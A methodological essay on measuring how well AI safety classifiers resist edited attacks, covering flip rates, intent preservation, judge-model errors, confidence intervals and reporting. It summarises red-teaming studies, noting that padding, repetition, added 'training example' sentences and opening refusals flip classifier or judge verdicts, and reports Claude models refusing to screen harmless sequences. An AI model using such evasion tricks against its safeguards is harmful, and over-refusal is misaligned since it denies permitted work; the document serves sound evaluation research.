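A flipped verdict helps an attacker only if the edited text still asks for what the attacker wants and the model the classifier protects does it. Flip rates measure only how often the verdict changes, so they can include texts that no longer work as attacks.

### Three separate events

Suppose a classifier flags the request "Write ten fake five-star reviews for my kettle". A tester edits it in four ways:

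| Edited request | Verdict | Original intent | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for eight fake reviews | Malicious | Preserved | None, because the classifier blocks the request |
| Asks how shoppers can spot fake reviews | Benign | Lost | Explains the warning signs |
| Asks for the fake reviews indirectly | Benign | Preserved | Refuses |
| Asks for the fake reviews in other words | Benign | Preserved | Writes them |

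Three of the four edits flip the verdict, but only one attack succeeds. In the second row, "benign" is the correct verdict, and flagging the question would be a false alarm. The 75% flip rate counts this correct verdict as a failure.

The three events form a chain:

success rate = flip rate × share of flips with the intent preserved × share of those that the model acts on.

In the example, this is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. The calculation works only if all three figures come from the same texts.

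### How studies check that the intent survived

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker against two classifiers, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the edited prompt safe and GPT-4o judged that the prompt preserved the original harmful intent. GPT-4o compared the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential details. The wording, language or fictional setting could change. A prompt didn't count if it had become general discussion, criticism or advice on prevention, or if it preserved the intent only partly or ambiguously.

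With up to 60 queries per request, the attacker succeeded on 99.7% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3Guard and 99.2% against YuFeng-XGuard. It needed an average of only 2.7 queries against Qwen3Guard and 3.7 against YuFeng-XGuard. As with random flips, a long search gives GPT-4o's mistakes many chances to count as successes, but these averages are too low for that to explain most of the successes here.

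Qi and colleagues tested language models separately, and the attacker succeeded on 78.2% of the same requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker adapted its prompts to each target, so Claude might refuse the prompts that get past Qwen3Guard. Given these results, the success rate against a system with Qwen3Guard in front of Claude could be anywhere from zero to 78.2%, so it can't be calculated by multiplying 99.7% by 78.2%.

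Successful attacks on a language model can also differ in how much harm they do. Qi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the highest of five scores, for fully meeting the harmful request. GPT-5.5 gave such a response to 93.7% of requests. But it averaged only 0.53 on a second scale, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a highly specific and convincing answer. Even if every failed attack scored 0, the successful ones averaged only about 0.57.

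Other studies define preserved intent differently. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, combines evasion with how well people can still recognise the harmful intent. This makes sense for posts aimed at human readers, since a post that nobody understands does little harm. *D-Judge* (2026) uses a stricter test for rewritten responses. A model that predicts whether one text follows from another must find that the original and the rewrite imply each other. This test suits rewording but not added blocks of text, because a seed prompt doesn't imply the text an attacker adds, even when the whole prompt is still there.

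Without such a check, a test can show a false difference between classifiers. When Li and colleagues first tested requests translated into Chinese, 23% to 38% of blocked requests got past the language-model judges but only 8% got past JEV. They then found that the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. Once they had a translation of every request, the gap disappeared. The refusals had presumably replaced harmful requests with harmless text. If so, JEV had looked more robust partly because it flagged text it should have passed.

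Some seed prompts have no harmful intent even before they are edited. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten prompts from a published test set that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one of the prompts would clearly violate the rules, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A classifier that passes those two prompts is correct, whether or not they have been edited.

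### An added sentence that changes the request

It can be hard to tell whether a changed request keeps its harmful intent. For example, the sentence that got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra (95% confidence interval 44% to 67%) leaves the harmful request in place but limits the task to a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. Li and colleagues write that letting such a request through is "not necessarily a mistake", because giving that explanation causes little harm.

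Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the sentence separately. For the language-model judges, the request for a general explanation produced the whole effect, and the stated teaching purpose had none. For JEV, neither part worked alone. They suggest that JEV scores the harmful request inside the message, while the language-model judges score the requested answer. Both are reasonable ways to read a safety policy, so the gap between 56% for GPT-6 Astra and 9% for JEV may partly reflect a difference in what they assess.

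Under the success rule in *DARWIN*, most of these passes would probably not count, because a general discussion has replaced the request for harmful help. But the original request is still in the message, and an assistant might answer that too. If the assistant explained the method as well as the reasons, the classifier missed a working attack; otherwise, passing the message was correct. Li and colleagues did not measure what an assistant would write, so the share of harmful passes for GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere from 0% to 56%.

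A flipped phishing email still works as an attack if it would still deceive the recipient. Li and colleagues found that adding a sentence calling the email a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged. Noise doesn't explain this result, because Llama Guard 3's self-flip rate on emails was zero. The result shows that the classifier is easy to influence, but a recipient who reads the added sentence may also be less likely to fall for the email.

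### More flips but fewer successes

In *Overflip*, the September 2026 lengthening study, He, Lin and colleagues started with 92 malicious prompts that the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 had flagged. They compared repeating each prompt, padding it with harmless text, and reordering its words. Whenever a change flipped the classifier's verdict, they sent both the original and the edited prompt to GPT-4.1 Mini and recorded whether it accepted, rejected or misinterpreted each one.

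| Type of change | Verdicts flipped | Of these, accepted unedited | Accepted both unedited and edited | Misinterpreted after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 71 | 46 | 41 | 5 |
| Padding | 92 | 63 | 28 | 30 |
| Reordering | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

He and colleagues count 41 downstream successes for repetition and only 28 for padding, even though padding flipped every verdict and so ranks first by flip rate. Of the prompts that GPT-4.1 Mini had accepted unedited, it still accepted 89% after repetition but only 44% after padding. Much of the loss came from misinterpretation, so padding evidently made many prompts harder to understand.

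The counts of 41 and 28 leave out a few prompts that the model accepted only after the change. Including them raises the counts to 44 and 30 but doesn't change their order. "Accepted" is a loose standard, because it includes responses that carry out only part of the instructions.

Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer prompts, but repetition again succeeded more often than padding, with 13 successes against 6. The summary by He and colleagues lists 33 successes for repetition, but in their detailed results 33 is the number of prompts the model rejected both times, so the summary figure is probably a copying error.

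### Errors of the scoring model

Another model usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and its errors change the measured ASR. Let a be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the scoring model counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. These rates describe the scoring model, not the classifier under test. Then

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

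Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. The TPR and FPR below follow from the accuracy and ASR they give.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Scoring model's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The scoring model is equally accurate on both systems, but it produces a false gap of 14 points between them because it tends to miss successes on system A and count failures as successes on system B. Adding more test prompts would make the gap look more certain without correcting it.

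In published results, the choice of scorer has changed which model appeared more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based scorer, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT scorer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared scoring models with human labels and found that their accuracy depends heavily on the combination of attack and target model. A scoring model that works well on responses to paraphrased prompts may therefore do badly on responses to garbled text.

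A scoring model can also refuse to give a score. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), this happened for 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly where the attack had succeeded. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for each safeguard that didn't block prompts. The guard model's result would not have changed, because it blocked nearly every prompt before there was a response to score, so the other safeguards would have looked better in comparison than they were.

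### A reliability test of jailbreak judges

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four scoring models, or judges, much as testers use edited prompts to test classifiers. The test used 596 language-model responses from HarmBench, about 270 of which were judged harmful by a majority of three human annotators. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose language models given a short scoring instruction.

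Gao added four kinds of harmless wrapper around the harmful responses that each judge had flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The table also shows the share of all 270 harmful responses that stayed flagged under every wrapper.

| Judge | Harmful responses flagged | Flipped by at least one wrapper | Flagged under every wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | About 263 | 3.4% | 94% |
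| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 57% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 100% | 0% |

The classifier's denominator of 263 follows from its recall of 97.4%. The flip rates have small and very unequal denominators, and each describes a different set of responses. For 16 flips out of 16, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 100%, but the gap between the classifier and the language models is far too large to be due to chance. The last column is easier to compare because all four judges have the same denominator, but it also includes harmful responses that a judge missed without any wrapper.

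One wrapper, which opens the response with a refusal, flipped 39% to 88% of the language models' verdicts but only 0.4% of the classifier's. This matters for ASR because a model may refuse at first and then comply, and a scoring model whose verdict flips because of the refusal would count that attack as a failure.

Two annotators checked 80 randomly chosen responses whose verdicts had flipped. They agreed on 75, and a review of the other five found that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the five disagreements, the opening refusal had misled one of the annotators too. The flips in this test were therefore almost certainly errors by the judges.

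The classifier was much less robust against an attacker with access to its weights. A gradient-based search flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts (70%, confidence interval 54% to 86%). The language models' low recall may be partly due to their instructions, which Gao had not tuned. The study also didn't test larger commercial judges, so its results don't show how reliable GPT-4o was in *DARWIN*.

### Correcting a measured success rate

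If a tester knows the scoring model's TPR and FPR, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true success rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Gao proposes a simpler correction: multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5%, so this lowers every ASR by about 16%. But precision depends on the share of attacks that really succeed. About 45% of the responses in Gao's data were harmful, whereas a strong defence might let only 3% of attacks succeed.

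When attacks rarely succeed, most counted successes can be scoring errors. Gao's figures imply a false positive rate of about 16% for the HarmBench classifier, alongside a true positive rate of 97.4%. If 3% of attacks truly succeed, the expected measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0.974 × 3% + 0.16 × 97%, or about 18%. Multiplying that ASR by the classifier's precision gives 15%, still five times the true rate, while rearranging the formula to solve for the true rate gives 3%.

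The rearranged formula can also be wrong, because it assumes that TPR and FPR are the same in the new test as in the sample used to estimate them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the scoring model's errors separately for each target system and attack method. For a test of edits, this means having people label some responses for each type of edit. If TPR and FPR are close, a small error in either can change the estimate a lot, so a better scoring model is more useful than a correction.

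### Testing the classifier alone or the whole system

One reason to test only the classifier is that it takes fewer resources. He and colleagues ran all nine classifiers on a laptop, whereas a test of the whole system also needs a response from the protected model and usually a scoring model to assess it. Classifier results are also easier to repeat, because a downloaded classifier stays the same, while a company can change or withdraw a commercial model. He and colleagues warn that random variation in GPT-4.1 Mini's responses may make their downstream results hard to reproduce exactly.

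A flip rate also doesn't depend on the model behind the classifier. After repetition, the same 71 prompts got past Prompt Guard 2, but GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 44 of them and Llama 3.1 8B only 18. An operator using Llama might not notice how weak the classifier is, and switching to GPT-4.1 Mini would then more than double the number of successful attacks.

Supporters of whole-system tests can point to padding, which would have ranked first by flip rate even though it led to fewer successful attacks. Whole-system tests also allow comparisons with safeguards that don't give verdicts. Because these safeguards never block prompts, a count of blocked prompts would miss their effect. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an attacker that wrote fluent prompts succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model. The guard model reduced that rate to 3%, while five of the six other safeguards left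 it within the margin of error of 74%.

The rule in *DARWIN* is a compromise. It excludes flips where the text has lost its intent, and the result doesn't depend on which model the classifier protects. But errors by the model that checks intent affect the result, and a prompt can confuse the protected model even when a careful judge still recognizes its intent.

Flips with preserved intent seem the better measure for comparing two classifiers, because refusals by the model behind them don't affect the result. An operator deciding whether to release a product needs the success rate of the whole system. Measuring that too needn't double the work, since only prompts that get past the classifier have to go to the model. The unedited versions of those prompts are worth sending as well, as He and colleagues did. GPT-4.1 Mini rejected or misinterpreted 25 of the 71 prompts in the repetition test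 even before any change, so a failure on the edited versions of those 25 is weak evidence about whether the edit damaged the attack.

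## Comparing classifiers and reporting results

A lower flip rate is evidence of a more robust classifier only if both classifiers' rates measure the same thing and measure it well. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two such conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence requires the two ASRs to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity requires each ASR to be a sound estimate of its quantity.

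They compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both survival rates more precise, but the comparison would still unfairly favor the new treatment.

A precise definition isn't enough either. In another of their examples, a tester defines an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure that almost perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

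### 392 tries against one

The clearest failure of the first condition in their paper is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack, generation exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks words. It used 49 settings and drew 8 responses per setting, for 392 tries per request. A scoring model then selected the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if a judge found that response harmful.

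The other attack was GCG, the search for optimised strings. It ran for 500 steps on each request, but the model answered only the final string, and only once. The 89% success rate is therefore based on the best of 392 responses per request, while GCG's 31% is based on a single response. By the formula for repeated attempts, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. A fairer test would also have let GCG try 392 of its 500 strings. We can't determine from the published figures which attack would have had the higher success rate in that test.

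To test how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 and drew 49 responses with each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the model picks its words most randomly. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, where repeated tries make the most difference.

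Unequal numbers of tries can also make an attack look better than sending the request unedited. An evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 tries per request but tried each unedited request only once. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and the unedited requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unedited request 50 times at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model, so repeating the unedited request may have worked better than they did.

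Published results for safety classifiers are also easy to compare wrongly. One added sentence got 9% of blocked requests past JEV, while a search that added opinions made JEV answer wrongly on 57.5% of questions. These figures come from different questions, different definitions of success and very different numbers of tries, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much stronger the second attack is.

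### One harness for eight systems

Results from separate papers rarely meet the first condition, because each team chooses its own attacks, thresholds and success rules. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *PIArena* that prompt-injection defences are hard to compare reliably without a shared platform. A good example of a shared design is the test Li and colleagues ran in October 2026, which covered JEV, five language-model judges, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, and took 64,478 calls.

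1. They drew 100 cases for each condition and used the same cases for every system.
2. They applied each edit once, so there was one edited text per case.
3. Every system received that text in the format it expects. JEV read it in its ordinary input field, and the language-model judges read it after instructions that restated JEV's questions.
4. The same thresholds turned every judge's answers into actions.
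5. They computed the same metrics for every system and compared each change with the system's self-flip rate.

They also fixed the version of each system, so an update in the middle of the test couldn't change the results.

The four tasks were moderating requests, detecting injections in tool results, choosing an agent's next action and detecting phishing emails. The ranking depended on the task:

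| System | Moderation: blocked requests that passed with one added sentence | Phishing: emails flagged unedited | Phishing: flagged emails that passed with two forged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 61% | 28% |
| Three GLM judges | 15–28% | 77–81% | 8–11% |

JEV had the lowest rate on moderation, where none of the requests it had blocked got through when the two forgeries were tried separately. On phishing, the GLM judges detected more emails and kept more of them blocked. Li and colleagues suggest that JEV does best when a text has one clear cue, whereas recognizing a phishing email requires considering its sender, links and tone together. This is plausible, but phishing was the only task of its type, and all the emails came from one English collection.

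The choice of metric also changed the ranking. When the systems had to choose an agent's next action, none chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time, so they look equal by that measure. But the injected text raised the average probability JEV assigned to that action by 0.064, compared with at most 0.015 for the language-model judges, which makes JEV look the weakest.

The harness doesn't hold everything constant. The same thresholds gave the systems different false-positive rates (FPRs) on moderation, which gave JEV an advantage in flip rate there. This matters less for injections and phishing, where JEV and the five language-model judges flagged at most 1% of benign texts. In the phishing test, Llama Guard 3 detected fewer phishing emails than those systems (52%) and flagged more legitimate ones (10%). The harness also ran the two small classifiers on only some of the tasks, Llama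 Guard 3 on two and Prompt Guard 2 only on injections, with its own threshold.

### Intervals when nothing flips

Li and colleagues report a 95% bootstrap interval for most of their rates. To compute the interval for a flip rate, they draw a new sample of the same size from the observed results, with some results repeated and others left out, and calculate its flip rate. They do this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

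This method fails when no decisions flip. JEV had blocked 79 harmful requests, and several forgeries got none of them through. Resampling 79 zeros gives only zeros, so the interval is [0, 0]. That interval is too narrow, because if the true flip rate were 2%, a test with 79 requests would still have a 20% chance of finding no flips.

The Wilson interval handles this case better. With no flips among n prompts, its lower limit is zero and its upper limit is

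z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If none of 79 flagged prompts flip, the upper limit on the flip rate is 3.84 / 82.84, or 4.6%. With 20 prompts the limit would be 16%, and with 300 it would be 1.3%. To claim a flip rate below 1% with this method, a tester needs at least 381 flagged prompts and no flips.

The same calculation applies to other measured rates of 0%. JEV's FPR of 0% in the phishing test comes from 100 legitimate emails, so the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. Llama Guard 3 never changed its verdict when Li and colleagues re-sent 200 emails twice each. Its true self-flip rate could be as high as 0.95% if all 400 comparisons are independent, or 1.9% if we count only the 200 emails.

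Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, warn about the bootstrap for the same reason. Their software screens plans for editing genomes and either allows them, sends them to a reviewer or refuses them. It was right in all 248 decisions it labelled high-confidence. They report an exact interval of 98.5% to 100%, because a bootstrap would put both ends at 100%, which readers might mistake for evidence about future errors.

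### Denominators that shrink or vanish

A flip rate of 0% can also occur when a classifier flags none of the unedited seeds. Its flip rate over flagged seeds is then 0/0, which is undefined, but software that replaces undefined results with zero would report it as a perfect 0%.

Prompt Guard 2 would have flagged nothing in Li and colleagues' injection test without its lower threshold. When a classifier flags nothing, a results table should show "not defined, 0 flagged".

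Missing answers can distort a rate even when some answers remain to calculate it from. Ali and colleagues asked language models to screen 482 protein sequences that stood in for dangerous toxins, along with 362 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 of the toxin stand-ins and 136 of the harmless sequences.

| Model and counting rule | Toxin stand-ins flagged | Harmless sequences flagged |
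|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, refusals left out | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, refusals count as flags | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, refusals left out | 28.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, refusals count as flags | 83.0% | 8.0% |

As with other missing verdicts, whether to count a refusal as a detection depends on whether the application blocks a text that gets no answer. Even if it does, a refusal is weak evidence that the model recognised the danger, and Sonnet also refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. Ali and colleagues publish the results both ways and give raw counts of refusals, missing calls and technical failures in separate columns, so readers can apply the rule that fits their application.

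### Paired tests

Suppose a tester sends the same edited prompts to classifiers A and B. Both flag 100 of the seed prompts before editing, and the edits then have these effects:

| | B's verdict flips | B's verdict holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's verdict flips | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| A's verdict holds | 3 | 75 | 78 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

Classifier A's flip rate is 22%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 15% to 31%, and classifier B's is 13%, with an interval of 8% to 21%. The intervals overlap, and a standard test that treats the results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.09. A reader might conclude that the difference could well be due to chance.

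But both classifiers received the same prompts, and that is useful information. On 85 of them, the two behaved alike, so these prompts don't help to decide which one is more robust. McNemar's test uses only the 15 prompts on which they differed. If A and B were equally robust, each of these prompts would be as likely to flip for A alone as for B alone, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

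2 × [C(15, 0) + C(15, 1) + C(15, 2) + C(15, 3)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 576 / 32,768 = 0.035.

The difference of 9 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 2 to 16 points, is fairly good evidence that B's verdicts are harder to flip. Treating the samples as separate would give an interval of −1 to 19 points.

Li and colleagues instead check whether two intervals overlap and, if they do, treat the systems as indistinguishable. This rule is too strict. The sentence that made requests look less serious got 7 of 79 blocked requests past JEV and 22 of 88 past GLM-5.3. Because the intervals, 3% to 15% and 15% to 34%, just touch, Li and colleagues do not claim a difference, but even a test for separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.01. A paired test would be more suitable because both systems received the same requests, but it needs the outcome for each request.

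A p-value of 0.01 is also weaker evidence when it comes from one of many tests. Li and colleagues tried fifty attack variants. Comparing two equally robust systems on fifty unrelated variants, and calling every p-value below 0.05 significant, would produce about two or three false findings on average. The tester should choose the main comparisons in advance or correct for multiple tests.

Restricting a paired test to prompts that both classifiers flag has a cost, because it ignores attacks that only one of them catches. Suppose the 100 shared prompts came from a set of 150 attacks, and A and B have the same FPR:

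| Attacks, by which classifier flagged them unedited | Number | Blocked by A in every version | Blocked by B in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 78 | 87 |
| Only A | 40 | 28 | 0 |
| Only B | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All attacks | 150 | 106 (71%) | 90 (60%) |

B is more robust on the shared prompts, but A blocks more of the 150 attacks overall because it catches many that B misses from the start. Although both results are correct, an operator choosing between the classifiers would care more about the overall result.

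The shared set can also be very small. The 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11 of 100 injections, so a paired comparison with any other system could use at most those 11. Comparing recall under editing at the same FPR avoids both problems, and McNemar's test works for those outcomes too.

### Near-duplicate attacks

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If the 12 prompts that flipped only for A were rewordings of two attacks, they would be closer to two pieces of evidence than to twelve, and the p-value of 0.035 would mean very little.

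A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each group of related prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 200 prompts in 20 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 200 / 5.5, or about 36. If no verdict flipped, the upper limit on the flip rate would be about 10% instead of 1.9%.

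When no result flips, the tester can't estimate the correlation because every result is the same. Ali and colleagues therefore report both extremes. Their software refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts the upper limit on the refusal rate at 1.03% if the plans are independent. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 of them came from the same one and differed only in the name of a gene. Treating the templates as the independent units raises the upper limit to 63.2%. The right limit probably lies between the two, but the wide range shows how little information the 285 near-copies add.

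A test of protein sequences used a better method for its bootstrap intervals, sorting the 844 sequences into 444 groups by similarity and resampling whole groups. To do the same, testers of safety classifiers first have to decide which prompts are related.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) complicates this task. Zorz (2026) covered the research in a November news report, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against AI agents and retrained the agents on the successful attacks. On the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

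After one type of retraining, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks, the larger collection, and on 27.5% against the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. He, Wang and colleagues found that the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four combinations of model and training method.

These percentages come from only 40 test tasks, so they make the evidence look stronger than it is. The main result is 19 tasks against 11, but the other three combinations gave 11 against 10, 8 against 6 and, in the opposite direction, 5 against 6. The tasks were also unusually difficult to defend because, according to Zorz, the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model. The experiment supports the claim that more attacks don't reliably make a better defence, but it doesn't establish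 that they usually make a worse one.

The suggested explanation is that the tools repeated a few strategies in new words. To test this, He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and built a dictionary of strategies from the descriptions. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from a separate collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine stages, although both tools kept finding successful attacks. A tool given an extra reward for new strategies reached about 0.60.

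This research is about training data, but the same repetition would weaken a test set. Thousands of attacks that share a few strategies give a precise estimate of a classifier's performance on those strategies and almost no information about others. Removing texts with similar wording wouldn't solve the problem, because two attacks can use the same strategy with hardly any words in common. Both tools had mechanisms to encourage variety, but RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool satisfied its mechanism by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

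A tester should label each seed with its strategy as well as its source, report how many strategies the set contains, and give results for each strategy. Labelling strategies takes some judgement, especially when one attack combines several. Reporting intervals under two groupings would show how much the choice of grouping matters.

### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. The list below gives the details a reader needs to recalculate a flip rate or compare it with another. The example's figures are invented, and its intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

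| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and version | Classifier C, version 2.1, the same downloaded copy throughout |
| Threshold and how the tester set it | 0.62, the lowest with an FPR of at most 1% on 5,000 separate benign texts |
| True-positive rate (TPR) on unedited attacks | 200 of 250, or 80% (75% to 84%) |
| FPR on new benign texts | 22 of 2,000 unedited, or 1.1% (0.7% to 1.7%); 30 of 2,000 after the same 20 edits, or 1.5% |
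| Input handling | Segments of up to 512 tokens; the highest segment score counts; no truncation |
| Seeds | 250 attacks, one from each of 250 groups of related texts, using 14 strategies |
| Edit unit and order | One word replaced by a synonym; cumulative chain; random order, fixed in advance |
| Attacker knowledge | No access to verdicts or scores, so no feedback between edits |
| Budgets | 20 edits, 20 attempts and 20 classifier calls per seed, plus calls to confirm flips; no other model used |
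| Success rule | "Benign" in at least two of three further calls, and two human readers agree that the intent survived |
| Self-flip rate | 40 of 4,000 unchanged repeats, or 1.0%; under the success rule, 3 of 200 seeds flipped within 20 unchanged calls |
| Missing verdicts | 4 of 4,250 calls, counted as "malicious" because the application blocks such texts |
| Flip rate over flagged seeds | 50 of 200, or 25% (20% to 31%) |
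| All attacks that got through, edited or not | 100 of 250, or 40% (34% to 46%) |
| Survival data: flipped, intent lost, still flagged | After 5 edits: 18, 2, 180. After 10: 32, 5, 163. After 20: 50, 10, 140 |
| Median first-flip index | Over 20 |

The 40% figure is higher than the flip rate because it includes the 50 attacks that the classifier missed before editing. Noise explains few of the flips, since 50 seeds flipped with edits and only 3 flipped without them.

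The result covers synonym replacements made without feedback from the classifier. An attacker who could see the classifier's scores would probably do better, and this caveat should appear next to the flip rate in the report.

Anyone comparing two classifiers needs the four counts for McNemar's test: how many seeds flipped for both classifiers, for only the first, for only the second, and for neither. If a scoring model decides which attacks succeed, the report should also give that model's error rates for each system and attack method.

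### Publishing attack logs or only outcomes

A complete attack log contains every edited text, the classifier's score and verdict, and any response from the model behind the classifier. Other researchers can use it to apply a different success rule, check whether the edits preserved the original intent, and find mistakes that don't show up in summary figures. For example, a list of verdicts would not have revealed that some of the "translations" were refusals, which created a false gap between JEV and the language-model judges.

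Chouldechova and colleagues similarly write that differences in what success rates measure, and errors in scoring them, often can't be corrected afterwards unless the original team logged its data in great detail. They ran their own experiments on Llama 2 because reanalysing logged data wasn't enough.

The main argument against publishing a log of successful edits is that it contains texts that get past a classifier people may still be using. Updating a central service won't fix a downloadable classifier, since every user has a separate copy. Publishing the log can also spoil the test. If developers train on the published texts, later versions may do well on them without becoming more robust to new edits.

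Researchers can instead publish one row of outcomes for each seed, without the text. Each row could contain an ID, the group and strategy, the verdict on the unedited input, the first-flip index or the point of censoring, whether the intent survived, and the scores along the way. Readers can use these rows to recalculate intervals, run paired tests, draw survival curves and regroup related seeds.

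The experiment with PISmith and RL-Hammer shows how useful even 40 rows of outcomes would be. The totals of 19 and 11 successful attacks don't determine the result of a paired test. If the first agent failed on all 11 tasks that the second failed on, the tasks on which only one agent failed would split 8 to 0, and the p-value would be 0.008. If only 5 tasks were failed by both, the split would be 14 to 6 and the p-value 0.12. Publishing a yes-or-no outcome for each agent on each task would let readers calculate the p-value without disclosing any attack.

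Li and colleagues print all their attack variants in an appendix. Ali and colleagues publish outcomes for each protein sequence in their main comparison but leave out the sequences. They also publish digital fingerprints of their files so that others can check that the files haven't changed since. If attack texts were fingerprinted in the same way, a reviewer who later received the full log could check that the texts hadn't changed. Ali and colleagues note that a fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't prove when it was written.

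For most classifier tests, the best compromise seems to be publishing the outcomes for each seed and giving the full log to the developer and vetted researchers. Readers without access would still have to trust the tester's judgement of whether the edits preserved the seed's intent. If the seeds and edits are already public, withholding the log protects very little, so the case for full publication is stronger.

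In either case, the tester should keep the full log. Ali and colleagues did not keep the raw responses from their first set of language-model tests, so nobody can rescore them under a different rule.
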